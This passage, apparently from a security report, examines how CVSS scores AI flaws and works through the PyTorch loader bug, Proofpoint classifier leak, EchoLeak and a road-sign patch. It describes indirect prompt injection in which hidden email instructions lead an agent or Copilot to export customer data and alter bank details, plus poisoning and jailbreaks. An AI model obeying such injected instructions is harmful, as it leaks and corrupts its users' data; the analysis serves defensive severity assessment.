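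*SkillVetBench* (2026) argues that CVSS handles this sort of theft badly. It rates open-source skills for AI agents, which are packages that give an agent new instructions or abilities. Its Data Exposure and Supply Chain categories scored 1.84 and 2.30 in CVSS v4.0, yet both received a verdict of Suspicious. The paper attributes the gap to CVSS having no metric for data theft carried out through instructions. But FIRST's definition of Confidentiality doesn't depend on how the attacker gets the data, so an instruction that makes an agent send out private files counts as much as a program that does. Individual v4.0 scores have one decimal place, so 1.84 is presumably an average, and such a low average may mean that many of the vectors recorded no impact. If so, the low scores are due at least as much to the values chosen for the metrics as to the metrics themselves.

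### Integrity: wrong answers and hijacked instructions

FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and says that an attacker harms it by causing unauthorised changes to system data. An adversarial example only partly meets this definition, because the model's answer is false but the attacker has changed only their own picture, not a stored file. A scorer could therefore rate the integrity impact as None, reasoning that the model calculated its output as trained. NVIDIA makes a similar argument against giving models CVE identifiers.

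However, the answer is also data that the system produces and other software relies on, and the attacker has made it false without permission. This reading is better because, under the strict one, a picture or file that gets past a security filter scores 0.0. FIRST's wording for High also includes "a complete loss of protection".

The choice between Low and High depends on how much the attacker controls and how serious the result is. Low fits an attack that makes only a few answers wrong, or makes answers wrong in ways the attacker can't choose, as long as nothing serious follows. High fits an attack that lets the attacker get any answer they want, or that produces even one wrong answer that can lead to serious damage.

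The impact of prompt injection varies in the same way. The loss is High if an email assistant deletes the inbox, and Low if it adds a false but harmless line to a summary. None is defensible if an attacker only changes the style of a reply in their own chat session. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) gives prompt injection a High integrity loss and no other impact for one of the attack goals it studies. It takes exploitability values from similar CVE records, combines them along an attack tree (a diagram of the steps towards a goal), and adds the impact only at the goal. The same injection can therefore have different impacts for different goals. A Base score can reflect only one outcome, so the scorer has to choose the worst one that the attacker can confidently reach.

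Data poisoning fits FIRST's wording more easily, because the attacker actually modifies data. A hidden trigger that gives the attacker control over the model's answers supports a rating of High. Poisoning that makes the model slightly less accurate in unpredictable ways is rated Low.

### Availability: inputs that exhaust computation

Availability concerns the service itself, so a wrong answer that arrives on time doesn't reduce it. Spring and colleagues rated the availability impact of their attack on image classifiers High because a misclassified image could make a car crash. In CVSS v4.0, a crash that disables the car would count as a loss of availability in a subsequent system, while any injury to the passengers is scored under separate safety values.

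FIRST counts attacks that use up processor cycles as a loss of availability. A language model needs more computation to write a longer answer, so an input that prompts a very long one can use far more computation than an ordinary question. An injected instruction can also make an agent call the same tool repeatedly.

- **High:** one attacker can stop the service from answering anyone else. The outage need only last as long as the attack does.
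- **Low:** other users get slower answers or short interruptions, but the attacker can't shut them out completely.
- **None:** only the attacker's own requests are slow.

One of the attacks that Moia and colleagues scored under v3.1 has only one impact, a Low loss of availability. The attack requires a basic account and scores 4.3, which is Medium.

Some services add machines automatically when demand rises, so an attack that increases demand may go unnoticed by users but leave the owner with a large bill. FIRST places financial losses outside CVSS, so the correct value for availability is None however large the bill is. If the owner has set a spending limit and the service shuts down on reaching it, the same attack causes a High loss of availability.

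### One wrong output in two products

A wrong label is a nuisance in a photo tagger, but in a malware filter it lets malware through. If two companies make these products with their own models, each product gets its own CVE record and Base score, so the scores don't conflict. They do conflict when both companies use one image model published by a supplier, one to tag holiday photos and the other to check pictures of email attachments for signs of malware. The flaw in that model has a single Base score, and whoever assigns it has to assume a reasonable worst case.

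If malware filtering is a plausible use, the supplier should therefore enter High for Integrity. The Environmental metrics are meant to account for the difference between the two companies through security requirements and modified impacts. The security requirements reflect how much a loss would harm an organisation. For Integrity, the requirement is Low if the loss would have "only a limited adverse effect" on the organisation or people associated with it, Medium if the effect would be serious, and High if it would be catastrophic. The modified impacts replace the supplier's values with ones based on what the attack can do in a particular installation.

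The table starts from a High loss of integrity and no other impact, with every exploitability metric at its most severe value.

| What the customer enters | v3.1 | v4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the Base score stands | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Integrity requirement High | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Integrity requirement Low | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Modified Integrity Low | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Modified Integrity Low and Integrity requirement Low | 4.6 | 6.9 |
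| Modified Integrity None | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In v3.1, the requirement multiplies the Integrity weight by 1.5 for High, 1 for Medium and 0.5 for Low, so the two companies can end up 3.6 points apart. In v4.0, High is the default, so the malware filter company stays at 8.7. The lookup treats Medium and Low the same, so the photo company gets 7.9 with either, which is still a High severity rating even if its photo tags hardly matter to it.

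The photo company can lower its score further by setting Modified Integrity to Low. FIRST intends the modified metrics mainly for "mitigations and compensating controls", such as an employee who checks every tag before it appears. Without such a control, the company has a weaker case, but it can point out that the definition of Low depends on whether a change has serious consequences, and a wrong photo tag has none. The malware filter company could use the same setting if a second, unrelated scanner examines every attachment.

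All of this depends on customers adjusting the score themselves. If both companies rely on the published Base score of 8.7, the photo company may put off more important repairs to deal with a nuisance. A fixed pass mark makes this worse, since even an adjusted score of 6.9 is over the payment card industry's limit of 4.0.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the supplier considers only photo tagging and publishes Low, the score is 6.9, and the malware filter company has to notice the problem and override the value. FIRST allows customers to raise scores this way, but someone who reads only the number has no reason to. The supplier can help by stating in the advisory which use it assumed.

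### Scope and subsequent systems for an email agent

Suppose a company's AI agent reads each email as it arrives and has tools, including one that searches and edits the customer database. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions that make the agent export the whole customer list to the stranger's address and change the bank details on several accounts. The attack works every time, and the stranger needs no account and no action by anyone else. Sales staff also use the database directly, so it is a separate system from the agent. The company allowed the agent to use the database, but that permission doesn't extend to strangers who email the agent.

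In v3.1, Scope is Changed here, so the single set of impact values describes "the component that suffers the greatest impact", according to *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. That component is the database, where the loss of both confidentiality and integrity is High. The vector string therefore has AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for exploitability, S:C for Scope, and C:H/I:H/A:N for the impacts.

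- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.44 × 1) = 0.8064
- Impact = 7.52 × 0.7774 − 3.25 × 0.7864^15 = 5.758
- Exploitability = 3.887
- 1.08 × (5.758 + 3.887) = 10.42, which the cap reduces to 10.0

Nothing in this vector records what happened to the agent.

A CVSS v4.0 scorer rates the harm to the agent and the database separately. The agent followed a stranger's instructions for one task and then went back to normal, so its loss of integrity (VI) is Low. The damage to the database goes into the subsequent-system metrics, where confidentiality (SC) and integrity (SI) are both High. The other three impacts are None, and every exploitability metric has its most severe value.

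Its macrovector is 002101, which the lookup table lists at 7.9. Lowering the group for subsequent systems by one level would give 6.9, a difference of 1.0. Because the database stays available, the flaw is two of a possible five steps below the most severe vector in that group, so the group's deduction is two fifths of 1.0, or 0.4. The other three groups that have a lower macrovector deduct nothing, so the average of the four deductions is 0.1 and the score is 7.8.

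Two other readings of the same attack change the result:

| How the scorer describes the attack | v3.1 | v4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the database are one system | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| They are separate, and the agent has a Low loss of integrity | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| They are separate, and the agent has a High loss of integrity | 10.0 | 9.3 |

The stranger takes the same records in all three cases. In v3.1, treating the database as a separate system raises the score from 9.1 to 10.0. In v4.0, the same decision can lower it from 9.3 to 7.8, because the experts ranked harm to other systems as less severe than harm to the vulnerable system.

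The value entered for the agent's own loss of integrity now decides whether the severity is High or Critical. FIRST wants harm outside the vulnerable system recorded in the subsequent-system metrics, so the damage to the database is not a reason to raise the agent's integrity value, even though a stranger controlled everything the agent did. High is the right integrity value if the stranger can change the agent's long-term memory or standing instructions, so that it keeps obeying the stranger after the first email.

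The score stays at 7.8 whether the database holds medical records or newsletter subscriptions, and customers can't correct it by stating how important the database is. In v4.0, the security requirements affect the score only through losses in the vulnerable system, and they have no effect here because the agent itself has no High loss. Anyone who sorts flaws by score will rank this one below a flaw that lets an attacker steal less from a single system.

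### Harmful or biased output

A chatbot may write hateful text when a user asks for it. When it does, nobody's data leaks, the chatbot still works, and no one else's information changes. All six impact metrics in CVSS v4.0 are therefore None, so the score is 0.0 and the severity rating is None.

A scorer who finds this absurd might call the jailbreak a loss of integrity, because it defeats a protection the developers added. Mansour Bahar and Wazan must have entered some impact for the jailbreak GCG, since they scored it 7.5. The phrase "complete loss of protection" partly supports this view. But FIRST's examples for High concern an attacker who can modify protected files, and a user who gets an offensive reply to their own question has not modified anything that belongs to someone else.

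There is a good case for keeping such output out of CVSS. FIRST lists reputational damage among the factors outside the standard, and the harm depends heavily on who reads the text. If scorers counted every unwanted answer as a loss of integrity, a rude poem could get the same 8.7 as an attack that defeats a malware filter, and the scores would be less useful to administrators deciding what to repair first. The Environmental metrics wouldn't fix this, because they adjust losses of the same three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

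But readers can easily mistake a score of 0.0 for a finding that nothing is wrong. Barlow argues for rating these cases by their outcome instead, according to the kind of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's worst case. For example, hateful text does more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Under this approach, a crude jailbreak with a serious, repeatable result rates higher than a clever one whose output the customer doesn't care about.

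Barlow works for Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes that let companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Intigriti rates security findings with CVSS and safety findings with a separate severity table that it designs with each customer. The table is meant to reflect how much the problem would have harmed that customer. This makes sense for deciding what to pay a researcher, but it also means that two companies' ratings can't be compared and that harm to people outside the company may get little weight. If a bank's model unfairly refuses loans to one group, the applicants suffer most of the harm, while the bank may lose almost nothing unless a regulator or a newspaper finds out.

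Biased output belongs in CVSS when an attacker causes it by violating confidentiality, integrity or availability. If someone tampers with a bank's training data so that its lending model refuses certain applicants, Integrity is High because the attacker has modified the system's data with a serious result. If the same bias comes from the bank's own lending history, there is no attacker and nothing for CVSS to score, although the applicants are treated just as unfairly. An outcome-based scale can give both cases the same rating. A company that uses both systems should publish the two ratings side by side under separate names, because a High on a customer's own outcome-based scale doesn't measure the same thing as a High in CVSS.

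## Four vulnerabilities scored from start to finish

Three of the four cases are flaws in AI products with official CVSS vectors: an unsafe file loader in PyTorch, a leak of scores from a Proofpoint mail filter, and a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The fourth case, a printed patch that makes a car misread a road sign, is hypothetical and has no CVE identifier.

Only the PyTorch flaw has an official v4.0 vector. The other v4.0 scores come from FIRST's lookup table and the interpolation method in Debian's *cvss4.py*, a rewrite of Red Hat's calculator. Any v3.1 score without a named publisher comes from FIRST's equations. Each case also has a second score, calculated with only the most debatable metric changed, to show how much depends on a single judgement.

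### PyTorch: a code flaw in loading model files

PyTorch is a free library for building and running models. Its torch.load function reads a saved model from a file, which can contain commands as well as weights. Setting its weights_only option to True is meant to keep those commands from running. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with this setting. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32434.

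GitHub assigned the identifier and supplied a v4.0 vector that scores 9.3, according to the CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025). NVD added a v3.1 vector that scores 9.8, and GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, lists both vectors. The scores are both in the Critical range. The two organisations chose equivalent values for every metric, so the half-point difference comes from the version of CVSS. They gave no reasons in the record, but FIRST's definitions support most of the values.

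| Metric | v3.1 (NVD) | v4.0 (GitHub) | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Programs plausibly load model files that strangers send over the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | The same file works every time |
| Attack Requirements | Not in v3.1 | None | The attack needs no lucky timing or unusual deployment |
| Privileges Required | None | None | The attacker only has to supply a file |
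| User Interaction | None | None | A service may load files automatically |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | High for all three properties | High for all three properties | The attacker can run any command |
| Harm elsewhere | Scope Unchanged | None for all three properties | The commands run with the rights of the program that loaded the file |

Attack Complexity should be Low. The attacker gets round a security feature, weights_only, but that feature is the part that failed, so it shouldn't lower the score. The scorer also has to assume that the option is on. In v3.1, FIRST tells scorers to assume the configuration an attack needs if it is reasonable, which excludes disabling security features or ignoring the vendor's documented guidance. Developers who turned the option on were following PyTorch's documentation, which described loading with it on as safe, according to the advisory text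 in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch*.

User Interaction is the most debatable metric. The value None fits a website that automatically loads every model its users upload, because only the attacker has to act. FIRST's guidance is to score software libraries for a reasonable worst case, and such a website is plausible. If a researcher instead downloads a model and loads it by hand, None no longer fits. The researcher's action is close to one of FIRST's examples of Active, which is importing a file into the vulnerable system in a specific manner. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) describes an attacker who tricks a victim, and its v4.0 vector sets User Interaction to Active.

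This one change lowers the v3.1 score from 9.8 to 8.8 and the v4.0 score from 9.3 to 8.6, so both ratings drop from Critical to High. A scorer who has the researcher in mind should arguably set Attack Vector to Local too, since PyTorch reads the file from disk. That lowers the scores to 7.8 and 8.4, which are still High because the attacker still gains full control of the program.

The smaller databases differ from GitHub and NVD in other ways. Cybersecurity Help also sets Exploit Maturity to Unreported, which lowers its v4.0 score from 8.6 to 6.1 (Medium). Fluid Attacks lists GitHub's v4.0 vector beside a v3.1 vector with High Attack Complexity, Low integrity impact and no confidentiality or availability impact. The v3.1 vector has a Base score of 3.7 (Low), yet the same page rates the flaw Critical. An attacker who can run any command can also read files, so the v3.1 vector is probably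 a mistake.

### Proofpoint: a copied classifier and a filter that trusts the wrong email

In CVE-2019-20634, an attacker uses the scores in Proofpoint's email headers to copy the filter's classifier, then uses the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter scores favourably.

MITRE, which assigned the identifier, and NVD published identical v3.1 vectors with a score of 3.7 (Low), as GCVE (2020) shows. The values and the likely reasoning for them are as follows:

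- Attack Vector is Network because the filter handles mail from the internet.
- Attack Complexity is High because the attacker must collect many scores and train a copy, and v3.1 counts effort spent on preparation.
- Privileges Required and User Interaction are None, which assumes that an outsider can get hold of the headers. If the attacker needs a mailbox behind the filter, Privileges Required should be Low and the score is 3.1.
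- Scope is Unchanged because the scores and the classifier both belong to the filter.
- Confidentiality is Low because the headers reveal something about the classifier but not its full contents.
- Integrity and Availability are None, which means that the scorers counted the leak and not the malicious emails.

NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the official v4.0 assessment as not yet provided. A v4.0 scorer should change Attack Complexity to Low, because the attacker can read the headers without getting round a defence and v4.0 ignores how long an attack takes. Attack Requirements can be None, since the product added scores to the headers in normal use. The vector is then CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:L/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, with a score of 6.9 (Medium).

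The score therefore rises by 3.2 points without any change in the flaw or the harm the scorer counts. Most of the rise comes from v4.0 itself. If the scorer kept Attack Complexity at High, the v4.0 score would still be 6.3. NVD also published an older v2 score of 4.3 (Medium). A merchant subject to the payment card industry's limit of 4.0 would fail on the v2 or v4.0 score and pass on the v3.1 score.

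Integrity is the most debatable metric. MITRE and NVD may have treated the leak like FIRST's example of a stolen administrator's password and counted only the loss of confidentiality. Here, however, we know the attacker can use the stolen information against the filter that leaked it, and the goal in the CVE description is to deliver malicious emails.

High is defensible for Integrity because the filter is meant to keep malicious mail out, and one wrong score from it can let an attacker's email through. This raises the v3.1 score from 3.7 to 6.5 (Low to Medium) and the v4.0 score from 6.9 to 8.8 (Medium to High). A scorer who thinks the copied model only slightly improves the attacker's chances could enter Low instead. That raises the v3.1 score to 4.8 but leaves the v4.0 score at 6.9, because a Low Integrity loss doesn't change the v4.0 macrovector.

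The description doesn't include a success rate, which would help in choosing between Low and High. It also leaves unclear whether evasion is part of the flaw or a separate attack that the flaw makes easier. NVD adds to the uncertainty by classifying the flaw as CWE-697, Incorrect Comparison. That seems to describe a filter that misclassifies emails, but NVD's vector records only a leak.

### EchoLeak: Microsoft and NVD disagree

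Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a customer's emails and documents. Researchers found that an outsider could make it leak this data, and named the attack EchoLeak. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025 and that customers did not have to do anything.

The attack is an indirect prompt injection. PT Security's *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711* describes an email with hidden instructions, which take effect when the recipient later asks Copilot for help with a routine task. Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions, gathers data from services such as OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, and sends it to the attacker's server.

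Microsoft and NVD both scored the flaw under v3.1, and GCVE (2025) shows their vectors together. Both vectors have the exploitability values AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, a High loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability. They differ in two metrics:

- Microsoft entered Scope Changed and a Low loss of integrity, for a score of 9.3 (Critical).
- NVD entered Scope Unchanged and no loss of integrity, for a score of 7.5 (High).

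The whole difference of 1.8 points comes from Scope and Integrity. Changing these one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Scope | Integrity | v3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None (NVD's values) | 7.5 (High) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 (High) |
| Changed | None | 8.6 (High) |
| Changed | Low (Microsoft's values) | 9.3 (Critical) |

Scope accounts for 1.1 points and Integrity for 0.7, whichever changes first. Neither change is enough to make the flaw Critical without the other.

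Microsoft's choice of Changed makes sense if Copilot is a separate system from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, which have their own access controls. NVD's choice of Unchanged makes sense if the customer sees all of Microsoft 365 as one service. NVD could also argue that Copilot already had permission to read the files, but that argument is weaker because the permission was for the customer's employees and the attacker was an outsider. Sysdig, a security vendor, says other vendors' scores have also been inconsistent because of Scope.

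Microsoft's Integrity value is harder to defend. The CVE description mentions only disclosure. An attacker did make Copilot follow false instructions, which could be a Low loss of integrity for Copilot. But when Scope is Changed, the impact values describe the component that suffers most. Here that is the document store, where the attacker read data but changed nothing. A strict scorer who accepts Microsoft's Scope value would therefore set Integrity to None and get 8.6, which neither organisation published.

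Microsoft's full vector string also includes three Temporal values: exploit code is unproven, an official fix exists, and the report is confirmed. These lower the score from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.1 (High). The CVE record displays only the Base score beside the full string, so readers have to calculate the lower score themselves.

Other Copilot leaks have similar vectors. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a command injection scored 9.3, with the same vector that Microsoft gave EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists a leak through Copilot's Business Chat scored 7.5, with the Base values that NVD gave EchoLeak. The second page also lists Integrity as Low and a Temporal score of 7.1, but its vector has Integrity as None, which would give a Temporal score of 6.5. Low Integrity would give a Base score of 8.2 and a Temporal score of 7.1, so the page probably combines two assessments.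 Microsoft separately rates both leaks Critical, although the second has a CVSS rating of High.

### User Interaction and version 4.0 for EchoLeak

Microsoft and NVD both set User Interaction to None, which is the most debatable value in their vectors. Required is the better value in v3.1, as it was for the email assistant, because EchoLeak works only after the recipient asks Copilot a question. PT Security calls it a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a file or follow a link.

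Changing only this metric lowers Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2 (Critical to High) and NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5 (High to Medium). Changing Scope, on which the two organisations disagree, has the same effect on Microsoft's score. A reader who checks only where their vectors differ would miss this metric, because both organisations gave it the same value.

The attacker cannot exploit the flaw at will because they have to wait for someone to question Copilot. This is true even if office workers do so all day, as defenders of None could point out.

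Neither organisation published a v4.0 vector. A scorer can set Attack Complexity to Low if no default filter blocks a plainly worded version of the email, and Attack Requirements to None if routine questions usually make Copilot retrieve it. The impact values depend on where Copilot ends and the other services begin. The table keeps User Interaction at None so that the scores can be compared with the official ones.

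| How the scorer describes the harm | Impacts above None | v4.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 is one system that leaks data | VC:H | 8.7 (High) |
| Copilot is separate and only the other services' data leaks | VI:L, SC:H | 7.7 (High) |
| Copilot is separate, and its own data leaks as well | VC:H, VI:L, SC:H | 9.2 (Critical) |

Field Effect includes chat histories in the data that attackers could extract. If these are conversations with Copilot, the last row best matches Microsoft's view of the boundary. The first row matches NVD's view. The scores in those two rows differ by 0.5, compared with 1.8 in v3.1, but they still have different severity ratings.

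In v4.0, the harm to other services accounts for nearly all of that difference. Adding SC:H to the first row raises the score from 8.7 to 9.2, and then adding VI:L does not change it. The disputed Integrity value therefore matters much less than in v3.1. Setting User Interaction to Passive lowers the last row's score from 9.2 to 8.3 (Critical to High) and the first row's from 8.7 to 7.1, which is still High.

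### A printed patch on a road sign

Suppose a car's camera model reads speed limit signs, and the driver-assistance system adjusts the car's speed to match. Someone sticks a printed patch on a sign so that the model reads 30 as 80. The patch works on nearly every car of this type that passes in normal daylight. Each car still has a person at the wheel.

The vulnerable system is the whole driver-assistance system, including the camera, the model and the software that sets the speed. A driver buys and uses these parts as one function, so a wrong speed doesn't count as harm to a separate system. The scorer can set the metrics as follows.

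| Metric | v3.1 | v4.0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Adjacent | Adjacent | The attacker has to be near the car's route, but doesn't touch the car |
| Attack Complexity | Low | Low | The same patch works repeatedly, and no built-in defence blocks it |
| Attack Requirements | Not in v3.1 | None | Normal driving conditions are enough |
| Privileges Required | None | None | The attacker needs no access to the car's settings or files |
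| User Interaction | Required | Passive | A driver has to pass the sign in the ordinary course of driving |
| Confidentiality | None | None | The patch reveals no data |
| Integrity | High | High | The attacker causes a false reading with serious consequences |
| Availability | None | None | The system keeps running |
| Harm elsewhere | Scope Unchanged | None | The speed control is part of the vulnerable system |

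The v3.1 score is 5.7 and the v4.0 score is 6.9, both Medium. Neither Base score includes possible injury to people in the car. FIRST says human safety can count as a subsequent system in v4.0, but scorers record possible injuries through separate safety values.

Attack Vector is the most debatable metric, since no value fits a road sign attack well. The next table changes only that metric.

| Attack Vector | v3.1 score | v4.0 score | Argument for the value |
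|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) | One sign can affect many cars, so the attack is closer to a remote one |
| Adjacent | 5.7 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) | The attacker and the car share a location |
| Local | 5.5 (Medium) | 6.8 (Medium) | The car doesn't receive the attack through a network |
| Physical | 4.3 (Medium) | 5.1 (Medium) | The attacker handles a physical object |

Physical is probably the worst choice of attack vector, because the attacker never touches the car, and also the most tempting. Changing the vector from Adjacent to Network raises the v3.1 score by 0.8 without changing the rating. It raises the v4.0 score by only 0.2, but that changes the rating from Medium to High.

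Other metrics can also change with the facts of the case. For a driverless car, User Interaction is None, so with Attack Vector still at Adjacent, the scores are 6.5 in v3.1 and 7.1 in v4.0. If tests showed that the patch worked only at dusk, Attack Requirements would become Present in v4.0. The score can also depend on where the system's boundaries are drawn. With Scope Changed and the other values that Spring and colleagues chose for classifiers, the patch would score 10.0 in v3.1.

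### All the vectors and scores

The table splits each vector into exploitability and impact values. The last column shows the effect of changing only the metric named there. For EchoLeak, the v4.0 rows follow Microsoft's and NVD's views of the system boundary, but neither organisation published those vectors.

| Flaw and scorer | Version | Exploitability | Impact | Score | After one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
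| PyTorch, NVD | v3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | Scope Unchanged; C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.8 (Critical) | User Interaction Required: 8.8 (High) |
| PyTorch, GitHub | v4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | Vulnerable system VC:H/VI:H/VA:H; subsequent SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | 9.3 (Critical) | User Interaction Active: 8.6 (High) |
| Proofpoint, MITRE and NVD | v3.1 | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N | Scope Unchanged; C:L/I:N/A:N | 3.7 (Low) | Integrity High: 6.5 (Medium) |
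| Proofpoint, no official scorer | v4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | Vulnerable system VC:L/VI:N/VA:N; subsequent SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | 6.9 (Medium) | Integrity High: 8.8 (High) |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft | v3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | Scope Changed; C:H/I:L/A:N | 9.3 (Critical) | User Interaction Required: 8.2 (High) |
| EchoLeak, NVD | v3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | Scope Unchanged; C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.5 (High) | User Interaction Required: 6.5 (Medium) |
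| EchoLeak, Microsoft's boundary | v4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | Vulnerable system VC:H/VI:L/VA:N; subsequent SC:H/SI:N/SA:N | 9.2 (Critical) | User Interaction Passive: 8.3 (High) |
| EchoLeak, NVD's boundary | v4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | Vulnerable system VC:H/VI:N/VA:N; subsequent SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | 8.7 (High) | User Interaction Passive: 7.1 (High) |
| Printed patch, hypothetical | v3.1 | AV:A/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R | Scope Unchanged; C:N/I:H/A:N | 5.7 (Medium) | Attack Vector Network: 6.5 (Medium) |
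| Printed patch, hypothetical | v4.0 | AV:A/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P | Vulnerable system VC:N/VI:H/VA:N; subsequent SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | 6.9 (Medium) | Attack Vector Network: 7.1 (High) |

A difference in scores reflects the flaw if more facts about the attack would settle it, and the scorer if two people could agree on all the facts and still enter different values.

By this test, the PyTorch and Proofpoint scores differ mostly because the flaws differ. The PyTorch flaw lets an attacker run any command, while the Proofpoint flaw reveals part of a classifier's behaviour. The Microsoft and NVD scores differ because of the scorers. Both scored the same attack, and a better description of it wouldn't settle whether Copilot and SharePoint are one system. The printed patch's Attack Vector also depends on the scorer, because nobody disputes where the attacker stands.

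Proofpoint's Integrity value depends partly on how often the copied classifier helps an email get through, which tests could show, and partly on whether scorers count that as harm from the leak. PyTorch's User Interaction value also depends on which user the scorer imagines.

When organisations follow different scoring conventions, their scores can rank flaws in the wrong order. If one scorer enters Required for User Interaction on the PyTorch flaw and Microsoft enters None for EchoLeak, the PyTorch flaw scores 8.8 and EchoLeak 9.3. If both enter None, the PyTorch flaw scores higher, at 9.8 to EchoLeak's 9.3. It also scores higher if both enter Required, at 8.8 to 8.2. A security team that compares flaws from several suppliers should therefore first make the contested values consistent.

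Some differences come from the version of CVSS instead. In v3.1, the printed patch scores two points more than the Proofpoint flaw. In v4.0, both score 6.9, so a dangerous misreading that requires a nearby attacker and a passing driver gets the same score as a minor leak that anyone on the internet can exploit.

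## Scoring flaws that can injure people with the MITRE medical device rubric

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet change that rate has a High integrity impact and, if it has no other impact, scores 7.5 in CVSS v3.1. A flaw that lets an attacker rewrite every page of a hospital's website also scores 7.5. The Base score rates effects on data and services, so it doesn't reflect that the first flaw could cause an overdose.

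Timing causes a similar problem. Coley and Chase (2019) point out in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* that losing a device's recent event history for five seconds may not affect a diagnosis, while a one-minute delay in an emergency room may be fatal. An analyst who knows computers but not hospitals could enter Low for Availability in both cases.

CVE-2019-10966, a flaw in certain GE anaesthesia machines, scored 5.3 (Medium) even though an attacker could use it to tamper with the gas mixture and pressure. Elad Luz of the security firm CyberMDX, who reported the flaw, calculated 9.1 with MITRE's rubric, according to SC Magazine's *FDA vulnerability grading system proves all risk not created equal*. A score of 9.1 fits an easy network attack with High losses of two security properties, but GE's engineers might have answered the rubric's questions differently.

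### The questions behind each metric

MITRE wrote the rubric under contract to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with help from manufacturers, hospitals, and security and safety specialists. Version 0.12.04, dated September 2019, applies to CVSS v3.0. CVSS v3.1 kept the same Base equations.

Analysts who use the rubric answer short questions instead of picking metric values directly, and a decision diagram for each metric maps their answers to a value. Coley and Chase recommend doing this as a group whose combined expertise covers security, device engineering, patient health, clinical routine and hospital IT.

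| Metric | Questions | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Does the attack use a communication protocol? If so, is it internet protocol (IP), and if not, is it wireless with a range of about 10 feet or less? If there is no protocol, must the attacker touch the device? | Network for IP, Local for short-range wireless, Adjacent for other links. Without a protocol, Physical if the attacker must touch the device and Local if not |
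| Attack Complexity | Can the attacker try the attack at will, without special circumstances or other attacks first? | Low if yes, High if no |
| Privileges Required | Does the device have logins with different privilege levels? Must the attacker be authorised, and as an administrator? | None unless the device has such logins and the attacker needs one, then Low or High |
| User Interaction | Must another person do something? | Required if yes, None if no |
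| Scope | Can the attacker affect a component under a different authority? | Changed if yes, Unchanged if no |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | Can the attacker read, alter or block each of six kinds of data or function? | The most severe answer for each property |

The six kinds of data or function in the last row are:

- personal and health information that identifies patients
- diagnosis or monitoring
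- delivery of therapy
- clinical workflow, meaning how staff organise care
- private system data, such as passwords and keys
- anything else critical or sensitive

The analyst answers three questions for each kind, 18 in total. Most answers can be High, Low, None or Unknown, and Coley and Chase define the levels in clinical terms. Altering therapy data is High if the attacker can use it to change, prevent or significantly delay treatment, and Low if it causes only a minor delay or an inconvenience to staff. Any readable patient information counts as High, because they treat a privacy breach as something that either happened or didn't.

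A single High answer makes the whole property High. A single Unknown does too, because the rubric assigns the worst case whenever the analyst doesn't know. A team that answered Unknown to every Base question would score 10.0.

The rubric departs from FIRST's definitions in places. It classifies a Bluetooth Low Energy link with a range under 10 feet as Local, although FIRST treats Bluetooth as Adjacent. It also lets hospitals with an effective firewall lower Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent in the Environmental metrics. Coley and Chase concede that this is probably inconsistent with CVSS v3.0, but hospitals that maintain such defences expect them to lower the score.

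### What changes the number and what only informs

The analyst records every answer in an extended vector, which has the same syntax as a CVSS vector string but uses codes that begin with X. For example, XIT:H means an attacker can seriously alter therapy data. Unlike the ordinary vector string, these codes show why Integrity is High.

Patient safety enters the rubric in three places, but only two of them can change the score. The first is the impact questions, which can lead an analyst to enter High where they might otherwise have entered Low. The second is a warning that doesn't affect the score, marked PIPS ("Potential Impact to Patient Safety") on 13 of the 18 questions. It means that the manufacturer may need a separate analysis of hazards to patients to determine whether it must report the flaw to the FDA.

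The third is the security requirements in the Environmental metrics. For each property, the analyst considers whether a loss could have a catastrophic effect by delaying therapy, causing the wrong therapy, or affecting patient data, reputation, money or operations. A single Yes or Unknown sets the requirement to High and raises the score, so a threat to a hospital's finances can raise it as much as a threat to a patient. Coley and Chase note that a rubric for safety alone would not set the requirement to High because of reputation or money.

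Several other answers are recorded purely for information:

- whether the attacker can expose the data of 500 or more patients, which may trigger legal duties to notify them
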